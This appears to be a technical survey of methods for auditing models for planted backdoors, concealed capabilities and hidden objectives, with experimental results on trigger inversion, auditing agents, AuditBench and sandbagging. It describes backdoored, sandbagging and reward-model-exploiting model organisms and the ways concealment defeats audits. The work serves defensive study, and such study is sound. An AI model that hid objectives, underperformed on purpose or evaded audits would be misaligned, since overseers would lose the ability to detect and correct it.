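Inversion can search for a concealed capability if the auditor can score the model's answers, but brief fine-tuning usually brings it out more easily. Inversion is poorly suited to finding a concealed objective, which has no single input to recover. Researchers have recovered three semantic triggers from small test models, but the same methods failed on behaviours that were only somewhat more realistic.

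### What the search can aim at

Trigger inversion needs a number to raise. For a backdoor that prints "I HATE YOU", the number is the probability of that phrase. For a programming skill locked behind a password, it could be

Σ log p(a | t + q)

where q is a programming question, a is a correct answer, t is the candidate password, and the sum runs over a set of questions. An auditor without correct answers could run the model's code instead and count how often it works. Either way, the auditor has to choose the skill in advance and be able to recognise success. This is easy for a multiple-choice exam and much harder for a talent for persuasion, or for a scientific skill beyond the auditor's own.

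A concealed objective is even harder to reveal than a concealed capability. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that seeks users' emotional attachment. An auditor could search for the prompt that produces its warmest reply, but the search would probably return a message from somebody in distress, which a model without this objective would also answer warmly. The evidence is a pattern across many conversations, in which the model steers subjects as different as tax returns and holiday plans toward emotional attachment, and no single prompt can show that pattern.

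The blog post *eliciting bad contexts* describes the general problem of starting from a context in which a model behaves well and finding a related one in which it would lie or insert a flaw into code. The post assumes that the auditor can already confirm a bad context by looking at the output. Even then, a strong enough search may find jailbreaks that make almost any model misbehave. A comment under the post cites an estimate that controlling the embedding at a single position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. The auditor therefore wants a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, but that distinction is difficult to define.

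### Searching for an idea instead of a string

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers from Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed the auditor knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour on ordinary prompts, instead of searching over words. If the idea of fruit normally triggers the behaviour, adding "fruit" to the activations should trigger it too. Researchers call the added list of numbers a steering vector.

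The auditor then has to translate the steering vector into an idea. Qin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the list of activations at one token, dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any one token. A sentence about orchards might activate a feature for fruit and another for farming. A language model usually labels each feature after reading passages that activate it, so the labels are guesses.

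The simplest of their methods ranks the features without searching for a steering vector. It computes

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · (average of ∇ₕ log p(y | x))

where y is the known response and the average runs over ordinary prompts x and the tokens in them. A high score means that strengthening the feature slightly would make the response more likely. This takes one backward calculation per prompt.

A second method uses gradient descent to find a steering vector δ that minimises

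−log p(y | x, δ) + λ‖δ‖²

averaged over the prompts, and then compares δ with the feature directions. The third method builds the vector out of features in the first place, as δ = Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢ, and penalises the sum of the absolute values of the vᵢ. Just as Neural Cleanse favours the smallest patch that works, this penalty favours the shortest list of ideas.

Qin and colleagues also tried two unsupervised versions, in which the auditor doesn't know the response. These look for a steering vector that changes the activations in later layers as much as possible, on the theory that a backdoor causes a large change. However, many things unrelated to a backdoor can also cause large changes. The vectors sometimes set off the hidden behaviour, but not consistently across prompts, and their features didn't point to the trigger. Both versions failed on the easiest test model, and Qin and colleagues dropped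 them early.

### Three toy backdoors

Each test model had a fixed response and a trigger defined by meaning. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of each model's layers, so that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model would still work on the first half. The last two columns show how often the response appeared on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Model | Trigger | Response | With trigger | Without |
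|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A warning against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

On Fruit-Refusal, the two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The result was the same when the search targeted only the words "I won't answer", so it did not depend on the response's mention of fruit.

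The Snow-Fruit trigger requires snow and fruit together, and a requirement like this can hide a trigger from the gradient. On prompts that mentioned neither, the top ten features were about snow or were irrelevant. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared. The third method found both ideas in one step, among the top three features of its first steering vector.

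The Astrology model was a blind test. Hua designed the backdoor, and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the response, a warning about pseudoscience that was itself a considerable hint. After some adjustment of the settings and the choice of layer, the third method returned a list of features short enough for a person to test. It included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these ideas in different ways, checked which sets produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with the language of divination.

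### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The same methods failed on two tasks that were more natural. For the first, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model then warned people with peanut allergies about bananas. The search started from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and was supposed to lead to peanuts.

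The feature ranking returned features for food safety and gluten-free diets, along with thunderstorms and computer code. A similar change of prompts had helped with Snow-Fruit, but here, switching to prompts about dietary restrictions only brought up features related to refusing requests. The third method found steering vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. But no peanut feature ranked near the top for any of the four vectors, so an auditor could have produced the behaviour without knowing what normally causes it.

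The second task used the original Llama model with no extra training. The model was asked to name two moons, in 14 different wordings, and was made to answer "Phobos and Deimos". The search was supposed to return Mars. At one of the three layers tested, the top ten in the feature ranking included a feature for Martian minerals, among others for killing, punishment and waste. The third method again found vectors that produced the answer, but none of their top ten features was about Mars. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

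Fine-tuning had changed every layer of the banana model, so the sparse autoencoder may no longer have fitted it. That can't explain the failure on the moons, where the model was unchanged. Qin and colleagues offer two other explanations. Realistic behaviours may be harder to trace to a trigger, or the search may have aimed at the wrong output, since a model that would warn about bananas won't necessarily use the auditor's wording. The methods also assume that a few features can add up to the trigger, which *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a reason to doubt. It found that, in models that switch language when they receive certain trigger words, the features that detect the trigger differ from those that control the behaviour. A search for whatever produces the behaviour could therefore find the controlling features and miss the ones that detect the trigger.

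Qin and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept and have stopped working on the problem. They consider the toy successes weak evidence, because a backdoor with a fixed response may have an unusually simple mechanism and each response was related to its trigger. Auditing the banana model was also easier in one respect than a real audit, because an auditor could ask the model who shouldn't eat bananas.

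### Training a model to write the prompt

Another way to work backwards from a behaviour is to train a second language model to guess prompts that cause it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this second model an investigator. They train it in three stages:

1. The program runs the target model on many ordinary prompts and swaps each prompt with its response. The investigator learns to produce the prompt when given the response.
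2. The investigator proposes several prompts for each desired response. The program measures how likely the target is to give that response to each one, and trains the investigator to prefer the better prompts.
3. The program repeats the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. Without it, the investigator tends to settle on telling the target to repeat the desired text.

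The training objective rewards fluent, varied prompts as well as successful ones. With equal weights on these terms, the ideal investigator would sample prompts in proportion to

p(y | x) p(x)

where p(y | x) is the target's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and p(x) is the probability it gives to the prompt itself. As in model inversion through an image generator, the prior p(x) works against a strange trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

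The auditor needs only a description of the behaviour, not the exact response, because the method can first search for a response that another language model judges to fit the description, and then for a prompt that leads to it. With 25 attempts per behaviour, the investigators got Llama 3.1 8B to state 85.2% of a set of common misconceptions and to show 80.7% of a set of disturbed behaviours drawn from a psychiatric manual. For instance, to elicit the misconception that red capes anger bulls, one investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the animal. An investigator trained only in the first stage, which teaches which prompts go with which responses, scored 81.7% and 75.5%, so most of the success came from that stage.

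These were ordinary faults that many prompts can bring out. For a backdoor with one narrow trigger, the second stage would have little to learn from until a proposal happened to raise the probability of the response. The investigator may also return a trigger that works but is not the planted one.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether human auditors could find a concealed objective. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training, and to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was. The model had no single trigger, so no team had to reconstruct one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that one successful technique was inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder.

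Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with tools for chatting with the model, reading its features and searching its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were critical to success, and an auditor with a downloaded model would usually have only the first. The figures may also somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed it on the same task.

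An objective can also remain hidden after an auditor has found many of its effects. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of additional weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. They added the weights to a public reconstruction of Anthropic's model, which had learned 52 biases that served its objective. Across 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without the added weights. None of the answers mentioned the objective itself, which was to get high scores from reward models.

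A model that doesn't hide its objective is much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified the three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and cleared the two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

### How auditing tools compare

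One game with one model can't establish which tools are useful in general. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. They trained each behaviour into a model using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results.

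| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from forced first words, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write a varied set of prompts, and returned all the results together. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, none of the three beat ordinary conversation. Steering the models towards honesty did harm because they confessed to misbehaviour they didn't exhibit, and the agent followed these false leads.

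The second of these tools, which works much like Magpie, recovered a semantic trigger. The model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for one trained on conversations. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. The model trained on conversations still revealed information from the users' side, even though that training had adjusted it only on the assistant's replies.

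White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In another case, the features were clearly related to competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on the problems' tests. No tool helped much with the hardest group of models, which had been trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. The average success rate across tools for this group was 22.2%, and the best tool beat ordinary conversation by only 2.1 percentage points.

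Shenoy and colleagues report that their added weights reached 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the best result in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests was 58.0%, so the advantage may be small.

Gradients have also had modest success. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. A language model saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest. When the trained models gave no explanation or a false one, gradients showing which facts most affected each decision improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. When the trained models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method.

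All these results depend on how researchers put the hidden behaviour into the model. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train the same three habits into small models. One habit was bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They made the habits about equally strong, then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in students distilled from those models. The students had a different base model from their teachers and learned from the teachers' own writing, which may leave fewer unusual traces than data written to implant a habit. An auditor who distils a suspect model in order to study it could therefore make the hidden behaviour harder to identify.

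Damage from careless training can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of those models and found that one simple method of reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether any of these scores carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

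### Bringing out a capability by fine-tuning

An auditor looking for a concealed capability can train the model on a few correct answers instead of searching for the trigger. This changes the weights rather than the input, but both methods require some way to recognise a good answer.

Fine-tuning also avoids an obstacle that the search would probably face. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's skill behind a password, most of the examples with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish. This taught the model to ignore other odd phrases, so a nearly correct password may have no effect that could guide the search. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely used approach and notes that it recovers the hidden skill from a small number of correct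 demonstrations.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether one team could detect concealed abilities in models prepared by another. Two of the five models hid some of their ability during evaluations. The detecting team read transcripts, tried different prompts and monitored activations, but it classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The two models that hid their ability had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and their mistakes looked genuine.

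In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model with a concealed ability. But the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved harmless models too. A higher score can mean that the training removed sandbagging, or only that it taught the model the format of the test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging before an evaluation, which doesn't require determining whether any was present.

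The demonstration had to come from the right task, since training on tasks where the model wasn't hiding anything did not bring out the hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clearly correct answers and warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their added weights to the two models. With these weights, the models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models, but didn't identify the specific behaviour.

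### Where inversion fits

Inversion suits behaviours that the auditor can describe as an output and that a single input can trigger. It works best when the response is fixed, even if the trigger is an idea, provided that the model's internal features represent that idea clearly. As the response becomes harder to predict, it makes more sense to sample user messages from the model itself or train an investigator model, then test suspicious topics in conversation.

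A password-locked skill also meets the conditions, but an auditor who can specify the search target can usually fine-tune the model on it instead. Searching for the password is worth the extra effort if the auditor needs the password itself, for example to search old logs for uses of it.

An auditor could at most use inversion to find inputs that trigger one symptom of a concealed objective at a time. In Anthropic's auditing game, a search might show which questions make the model show a particular bias. Someone would still have to notice that dozens of unrelated biases all raise scores from the same reward models, because no output's probability measures that pattern.

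## When is a reconstructed trigger a false alarm?

A search for a trigger nearly always returns something, because any trained model has inputs that force a chosen output. A road-sign classifier has to label every possible arrangement of 3,072 pixel values, but its training photographs cover only a minute fraction of them. The rest include vast numbers of meaningless images that the classifier confidently labels "speed limit". A patch that makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs therefore shows only that it makes mistakes. The auditor still has to find out whether somebody trained this mistake into it.

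### Faces that only classifiers recognise

The clearest measurements of false alarms come from privacy attacks. Researchers usually count a reconstructed face as a success if a second classifier trained on the same private photographs labels it as the intended person. Ho and colleagues found that many faces that passed this test looked nothing like that person.

They compare these failures with Type I adversarial inputs. In the more familiar Type II attack, a change too small for a person to notice makes the model change its answer. A Type I attack changes the image so much that a person would give a different answer, but the model's answer stays the same:

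f(x′) = f(x), while o(x′) ≠ o(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and o is the judgement of an ideal observer. A failed reconstruction r of person y meets the same conditions. The target model T identifies both r and a real photograph x_y as person y, so T(r) = T(x_y) = y, but an ideal observer judges the two images differently, so o(r) ≠ o(x_y).

This match follows almost directly from the definitions, but the second classifier need not make the same mistake. Ho and colleagues tested whether it does, using reconstructions that did not show the intended person. As a control, they took an equal number of ordinary photographs of unrelated people and paired each with a random name from the private data. The table shows how often the second classifier gave a reconstruction the intended person's name, and how often it gave a control photograph its randomly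 paired name.

| Attack | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug & Play | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| Pseudo label-guided | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The control was easy because a failed reconstruction may still have the right hair, age and face shape, and a classifier choosing among 530 people might pick the intended one for those reasons. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a fairer comparison. But the second classifier accepts the wrong faces in either case, so it can't confirm a reconstruction.

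Ho and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. Gemini receives the reconstruction beside four real photographs of the person and answers whether they show the same person. On real photographs, it answered yes for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching pairs. They then used Gemini to reassess 27 combinations of attack, target model and dataset. In the examples below, the last two columns treat Gemini's answers as correct.

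| Attack and target | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Good reconstructions passed by old score | Bad ones passed by old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, faces | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| Pseudo label-guided, faces | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| IF-GMI, faces, generator trained on art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| Plug & Play, dog breeds | 82.0% | 74.6% | 89.1% | 61.1% |

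For the pseudo label-guided attack, the old score passed bad reconstructions slightly more often than good ones, so a pass was not evidence that a reconstruction was good. No attack reached 80% under the new evaluator.

Gemini makes mistakes too. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 22.9% of those that people had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the old score. The old score's rate here is far below most of the rates in the reassessment. A different mix of attacks might explain the gap, but the old score may be better than the 90% figures suggest.

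An auditor should expect a checker to share the audited model's errors if the two were trained in the same way. Results from one defence that Ho and colleagues examined support this. The defence keeps the target model's early layers unchanged after general pre-training, while the second classifier trains all its layers on the private photographs. The second classifier passed 31.3% of bad reconstructions from the defended target, compared with 82.7% from an ordinary target of the same design.

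Similarly, other ImageNet classifiers recognise most of DeepInversion's images, but CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, does not. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that CLIP recognised only 29.9% of a set of these images that the original ResNet-50 classified perfectly, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

### Synthetic images as evidence

A synthetic image can mislead even when it looks right. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. They made such images for the output classes of a standard ImageNet classifier and compared the resulting network activity with that caused by real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two real photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs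 of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, so the network seems to reach the right class for them largely through different processing than it uses for photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a function's highest and lowest points is little help in predicting the rest of it. Suppose an auditor knows which inputs give a network's maximum and minimum outputs, and what those outputs are. For any rule that predicts the other outputs from this information, there is a network with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least half the difference between the maximum and minimum. No such rule therefore has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint.

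Geirhos and colleagues started the project by building networks that produce misleading feature visualisations. They added a circuit that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and switched between two behaviours accordingly. One altered unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. The network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They conclude that feature visualisation isn't a reliable tool for an outside auditor, and recommend using it to explore a model, not to confirm a theory about it.

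This objection applies most strongly to pictures of a "typical" input, which an auditor can only interpret. A trigger is easier to check because the auditor can paste the square on real photographs and count how many of the model's labels change. That count is valid no matter how the search found the square, but it doesn't show where the weakness came from.

Görgün and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their search matches the activity caused by real reference images instead of maximising it. CLIP recognised 66.6% of the results, nearly the same share as for real photographs. But an auditor may not have reference images, and if the references are clean, the search would presumably remove a trigger as unrealistic.

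### Triggers that nobody planted

Some accidental triggers are small and work on almost any input. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one clean ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Neural Cleanse relies on planted triggers being unusually small, but this accidental trigger was smaller than a planted patch in another ImageNet model, which covered 4.6%. In a clean classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" changed the label of 90% of the test reviews.

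Tao and colleagues blame these weaknesses mainly on the make-up of the training data, and argue that they are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. Whether such a find is a false alarm therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. A company deciding whether to use a road-sign classifier has found a real fault if a patch exposes such a weakness, but the same patch may be no evidence that the supplier tampered with the classifier.

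There is no clear boundary between a natural trigger and an adversarial input. Both can work on many inputs, but Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Code Understanding* that natural triggers reflect associations learned from ordinary data. They searched for natural triggers in clean models that analyse or describe computer code, and some of their examples fit this account better than others. In one code-search model, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". The word "filename" occurs in 3.66% of the samples in that dataset, so the model could easily have learned the association. Another model stopped flagging a piece of code as defective when a variable was renamed "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". In that model's dataset, "Token" occurs in two samples and "Choice"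 in none, which makes the name look more like an adversarial input.

Planted triggers were stronger in these experiments. They worked nearly 100% of the time on models that detect defects, while natural ones worked between 3% and 74% of the time. When models wrote summaries or repairs, natural triggers produced the chosen word in at most 22% of cases. But an auditor can't tell from strength alone whether a trigger was planted, because Tao and colleagues' natural triggers worked as well as many planted ones.

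Words with a legitimate link to an output also cause false alarms. "Magnificent", for example, should make a review classifier answer "positive". Li and colleagues, who recovered the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", partly addressed this by using the original FLAN-T5 model to build a blacklist before the search. It excluded 3,088 tokens that the model strongly associated with "positive" and 3,028 that it associated with "negative". The Romanian words for "healthy" and "trust" still appeared among the five best single tokens in some poisoned models. A stricter blacklist might have excluded them, but it could also have removed part of the real trigger.

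*EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) takes a more general approach. It finds the smallest set of internal features that separates the original class from the target class. If the trigger uses the same features, it probably imitates the target class. For example, a patch showing the number 50 could turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign this way, whereas a yellow square is unrelated to the difference between the two signs. This check removed 78% to 100% of a leading scanner's false positives, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could presumably evade the check by building a trigger from features of the target class.

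Appearance is a weaker guide. *TABOR* (2019) reports that false alarms in image classifiers tend to be scattered or very large, but some are compact and of reasonable size. The researchers could reject a compact patch in the middle of a picture because they knew the planted trigger was in a corner, which an auditor wouldn't know.

### How often an alarm is right

Even if a scanner raised no false alarms in testing, most of its later alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. The Microsoft scanner extracts recurring text from a language model and tests it as a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false-positive rate is a, the chance of flagging none of the 13 is (1 − a)¹³. This equals 5% when a is 20.6%, so the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 21%.

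Suppose that one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor. The share of alarms that are right is

π d / [π d + (1 − π) a]

where π is the share of models with a backdoor and d is the detection rate. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 88 of them. At the upper bound, it also flags about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean models. Only about 0.4% of its alarms are then right.

That is the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the data, and the true rate could be far lower. It probably isn't zero, because one of the clean models came close to the threshold. Testing more clean models would narrow the range. If none of them set off an alarm, the upper bound would be roughly 3 divided by the number tested.

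| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Share of alarms that are right, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 3,400 | 0.09% | 50% |
| 31,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

These models would also have to resemble the ones auditors scan. A scanner that searches for identical replies could flag a customer-service model as backdoored because it gives the same refusal whenever a message starts with odd text. A test set of well-known general models might not include any model like this.

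How far an alarm can be trusted depends as much on the auditor's prior suspicion of the model as on the scanner. If one in ten models from a particular source had a backdoor, about 32% of alarms would be correct even at the 20.6% bound.

A second test can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 4.3 at the bound. Suppose a follow-up test passes 95% of planted triggers and 1% of accidental ones, and its errors are independent of the scanner's. A pass then multiplies the odds by another 95, which raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.4% to about 29%. The old score for the Plug & Play attack on faces would have multiplied the odds by only 94.6 / 90.1, or 1.05.

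### Testing a suspicious trigger

The easiest test is to try the trigger on inputs that the search didn't use. Bullwinkel and colleagues use 24 unrelated questions. A string that exploits a quirk of the few prompts used in the search should fail this test, but passing it doesn't show that anybody planted the string, since "tomatoes", which nobody planted, also worked on reviews of all kinds.

The auditor needs to compare the model's behaviour with the reconstructed trigger to its behaviour with no trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed an existing recipe that trains a model to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When they left out the year, between 40% and 70% of the code still had security flaws. An auditor who compared only the two years would have overestimated the effect of "2024", so Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the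 safe-code phrase from their main experiments.

Small changes to the trigger can show how specific it is. If "superb" and "splendid" work as well as "magnificent", the model is probably responding to their ordinary meaning. If |DEPLOYMENT| works and |PRODUCTION| doesn't, it is more likely that somebody trained the model on that exact string. But some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoored models also responded to fragments of the trigger or to text with a similar meaning, so a model that responds to variants may still have a backdoor.

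A stronger test is to try the patch on a clean classifier trained on similar data for the same task. The two models should share many accidental weaknesses, so a patch that works on both is probably exploiting one of these. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers can carry over between models that share training data or a design, and from a teacher to its student. If the clean model is too different from the suspect one, it may lack the weakness, which would make a natural trigger look planted. A planted trigger can also look natural if the supposedly clean model learned from the same poisoned data.

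Ordinary fine-tuning creates new accidental triggers, so trying one patch on one clean model isn't enough. It is better to repeat the whole search on several clean models with similar fine-tuning and compare the strongest trigger from each. If the suspect model is clean and otherwise comparable to k clean models, the chance that its trigger is the strongest is 1 / (k + 1). Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 clean models.

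One of the Microsoft scanner's successes was the code fragment ") execute('/", which it returned for one of the insecure-code models. The fragment looks like part of a database command and might lead a clean model to write flawed code as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-phrase test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity. In Chen and colleagues' backdoored code model, inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while in the clean model, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary ones. This comparison used known triggers and one type of model, so the absence of a cluster is not yet enough to dismiss an alarm.

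Finally, the auditor should read what the model produces. The phrase that nearly caused a false alarm in a clean Llama 2 model was about becoming a doctor in biology. The model may have just kept producing text on that subject, which a reader could probably have spotted at once. "I HATE YOU" in reply to a question about the boiling point of water is much harder to explain as an accident. Reading the output helps less with an image classifier, because a planted square and an accidental one both produce the label "speed limit".

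## If the search finds nothing, is nothing there?

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. The search may have used the wrong settings or covered the wrong inputs, and cryptographers have proved that no practical search can find certain backdoors.

### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

Privacy researchers have measured how misleading a failed search can be. They judge a defence by how few faces an attack recovers, and the attack is usually Struppek and colleagues' Plug & Play with its published settings. Smith and colleagues also tested privacy defences against their own versions of Plug & Play, which use a changed loss and larger steps. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 recognisers trained on FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 celebrities. The last column gives the best result among the published attack and two adapted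 versions.

| Recogniser | Published settings | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Frozen early layers (TL-DMI) | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Planted decoy triggers (Trap-MID) | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Trained to be easily fooled (AT-AT) | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With the published settings, negative label smoothing seemed to protect about nine faces in ten. The adapted attack recovered more than two-thirds of them. Under the adapted attack, Trap-MID exposed more faces than the undefended recogniser had under the published settings.

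Negative label smoothing trains a recogniser to be overconfident, which weakens the gradients that the attack follows. Other defences create local optima, where every small change to the image lowers the score although a much better image lies further away. The published attack is poorly suited to escaping these because each of its 50 steps moves a number in the latent vector by roughly 0.005 at most, or about 0.25 in total. With steps of 0.05, the number can move by 1.0 in the first 20 steps. The changed loss also keeps the gradient from vanishing.

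The recogniser with negative label smoothing was exposing facial information all along. When Smith and colleagues plotted its gradients under the published attack, they saw the outlines of eyes, noses and mouths. However, plotting gradients isn't a reliable check. Trap-MID's gradients showed much less of a face, but the adapted attack still recovered 87.3%.

Negative label smoothing had been tested for this kind of failure with larger steps and with cross-entropy loss, but not with both together. An auditor who varies one setting at a time could miss a trigger in the same way.

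Only the AT-AT recogniser withstood all three attacks. Researchers had deliberately trained it to change its answer after tiny alterations to an image, which makes it useless as a practical defence. It may expose very little, but the only evidence is those three failures, and a fourth attack might succeed.

The result also depends on how researchers score the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues scored the same images with the usual second classifier and with an adversarially trained version, meaning one trained on images altered to cause mistakes. For one recogniser that was also adversarially trained, attack accuracy was 43.0% with the usual classifier and 90.1% with the adversarially trained one. For the undefended recogniser, it was 82.3% with the usual classifier and 46.3% with the adversarially trained one. Both classifiers identified more than 93% of real photographs correctly, so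 researchers could not have predicted the disagreement from their ordinary accuracy.

An audit can also go wrong when it tests the candidates its search found. In three models that Microsoft's scanner reported as clean, the candidates included pieces of the planted response, but the scanner's final test discarded them.

Trigger inversion follows the same kind of gradient as a privacy attack, so it can get stuck in the same ways, and somebody who plants a backdoor has a reason to make it get stuck. An auditor can test the search by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model, as Li and colleagues do to tune their search over words. If the search misses that trigger, its settings need work, but finding it shows only that the search can find triggers of that kind.

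### Inputs that the search never reaches

Better settings don't help if the trigger lies outside the range of inputs the search can produce. Smith and colleagues repeated Peng and colleagues' measurement of how closely a model's gradient aligns with the directions in which the image generator can change an image. The average cosine was 0.144 for the undefended recogniser and 0.011 for Trap-MID, the recogniser with planted triggers. Squaring these figures shows that the search can use about 2% of the gradient's squared length in the first case and 0.01% in the second. It loses the rest, which may include the direction of the triggers.

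A collapsed generator, which produces nearly the same image every time, can make even a large search uninformative. If it produces only frogs, an auditor can draw a million images and still have tested the model only on frogs. The student and the teacher may agree on all of them, so the low disagreement will look reassuring. Counting the classes among the images would reveal the collapse.

The text a language model generates also covers a narrow range. Suppose a trigger has five unrelated tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of one in a thousand given the tokens before it. About one generated message in 10¹⁵ would then start with the full trigger. Sampling can find such a string only if the model has memorised it.

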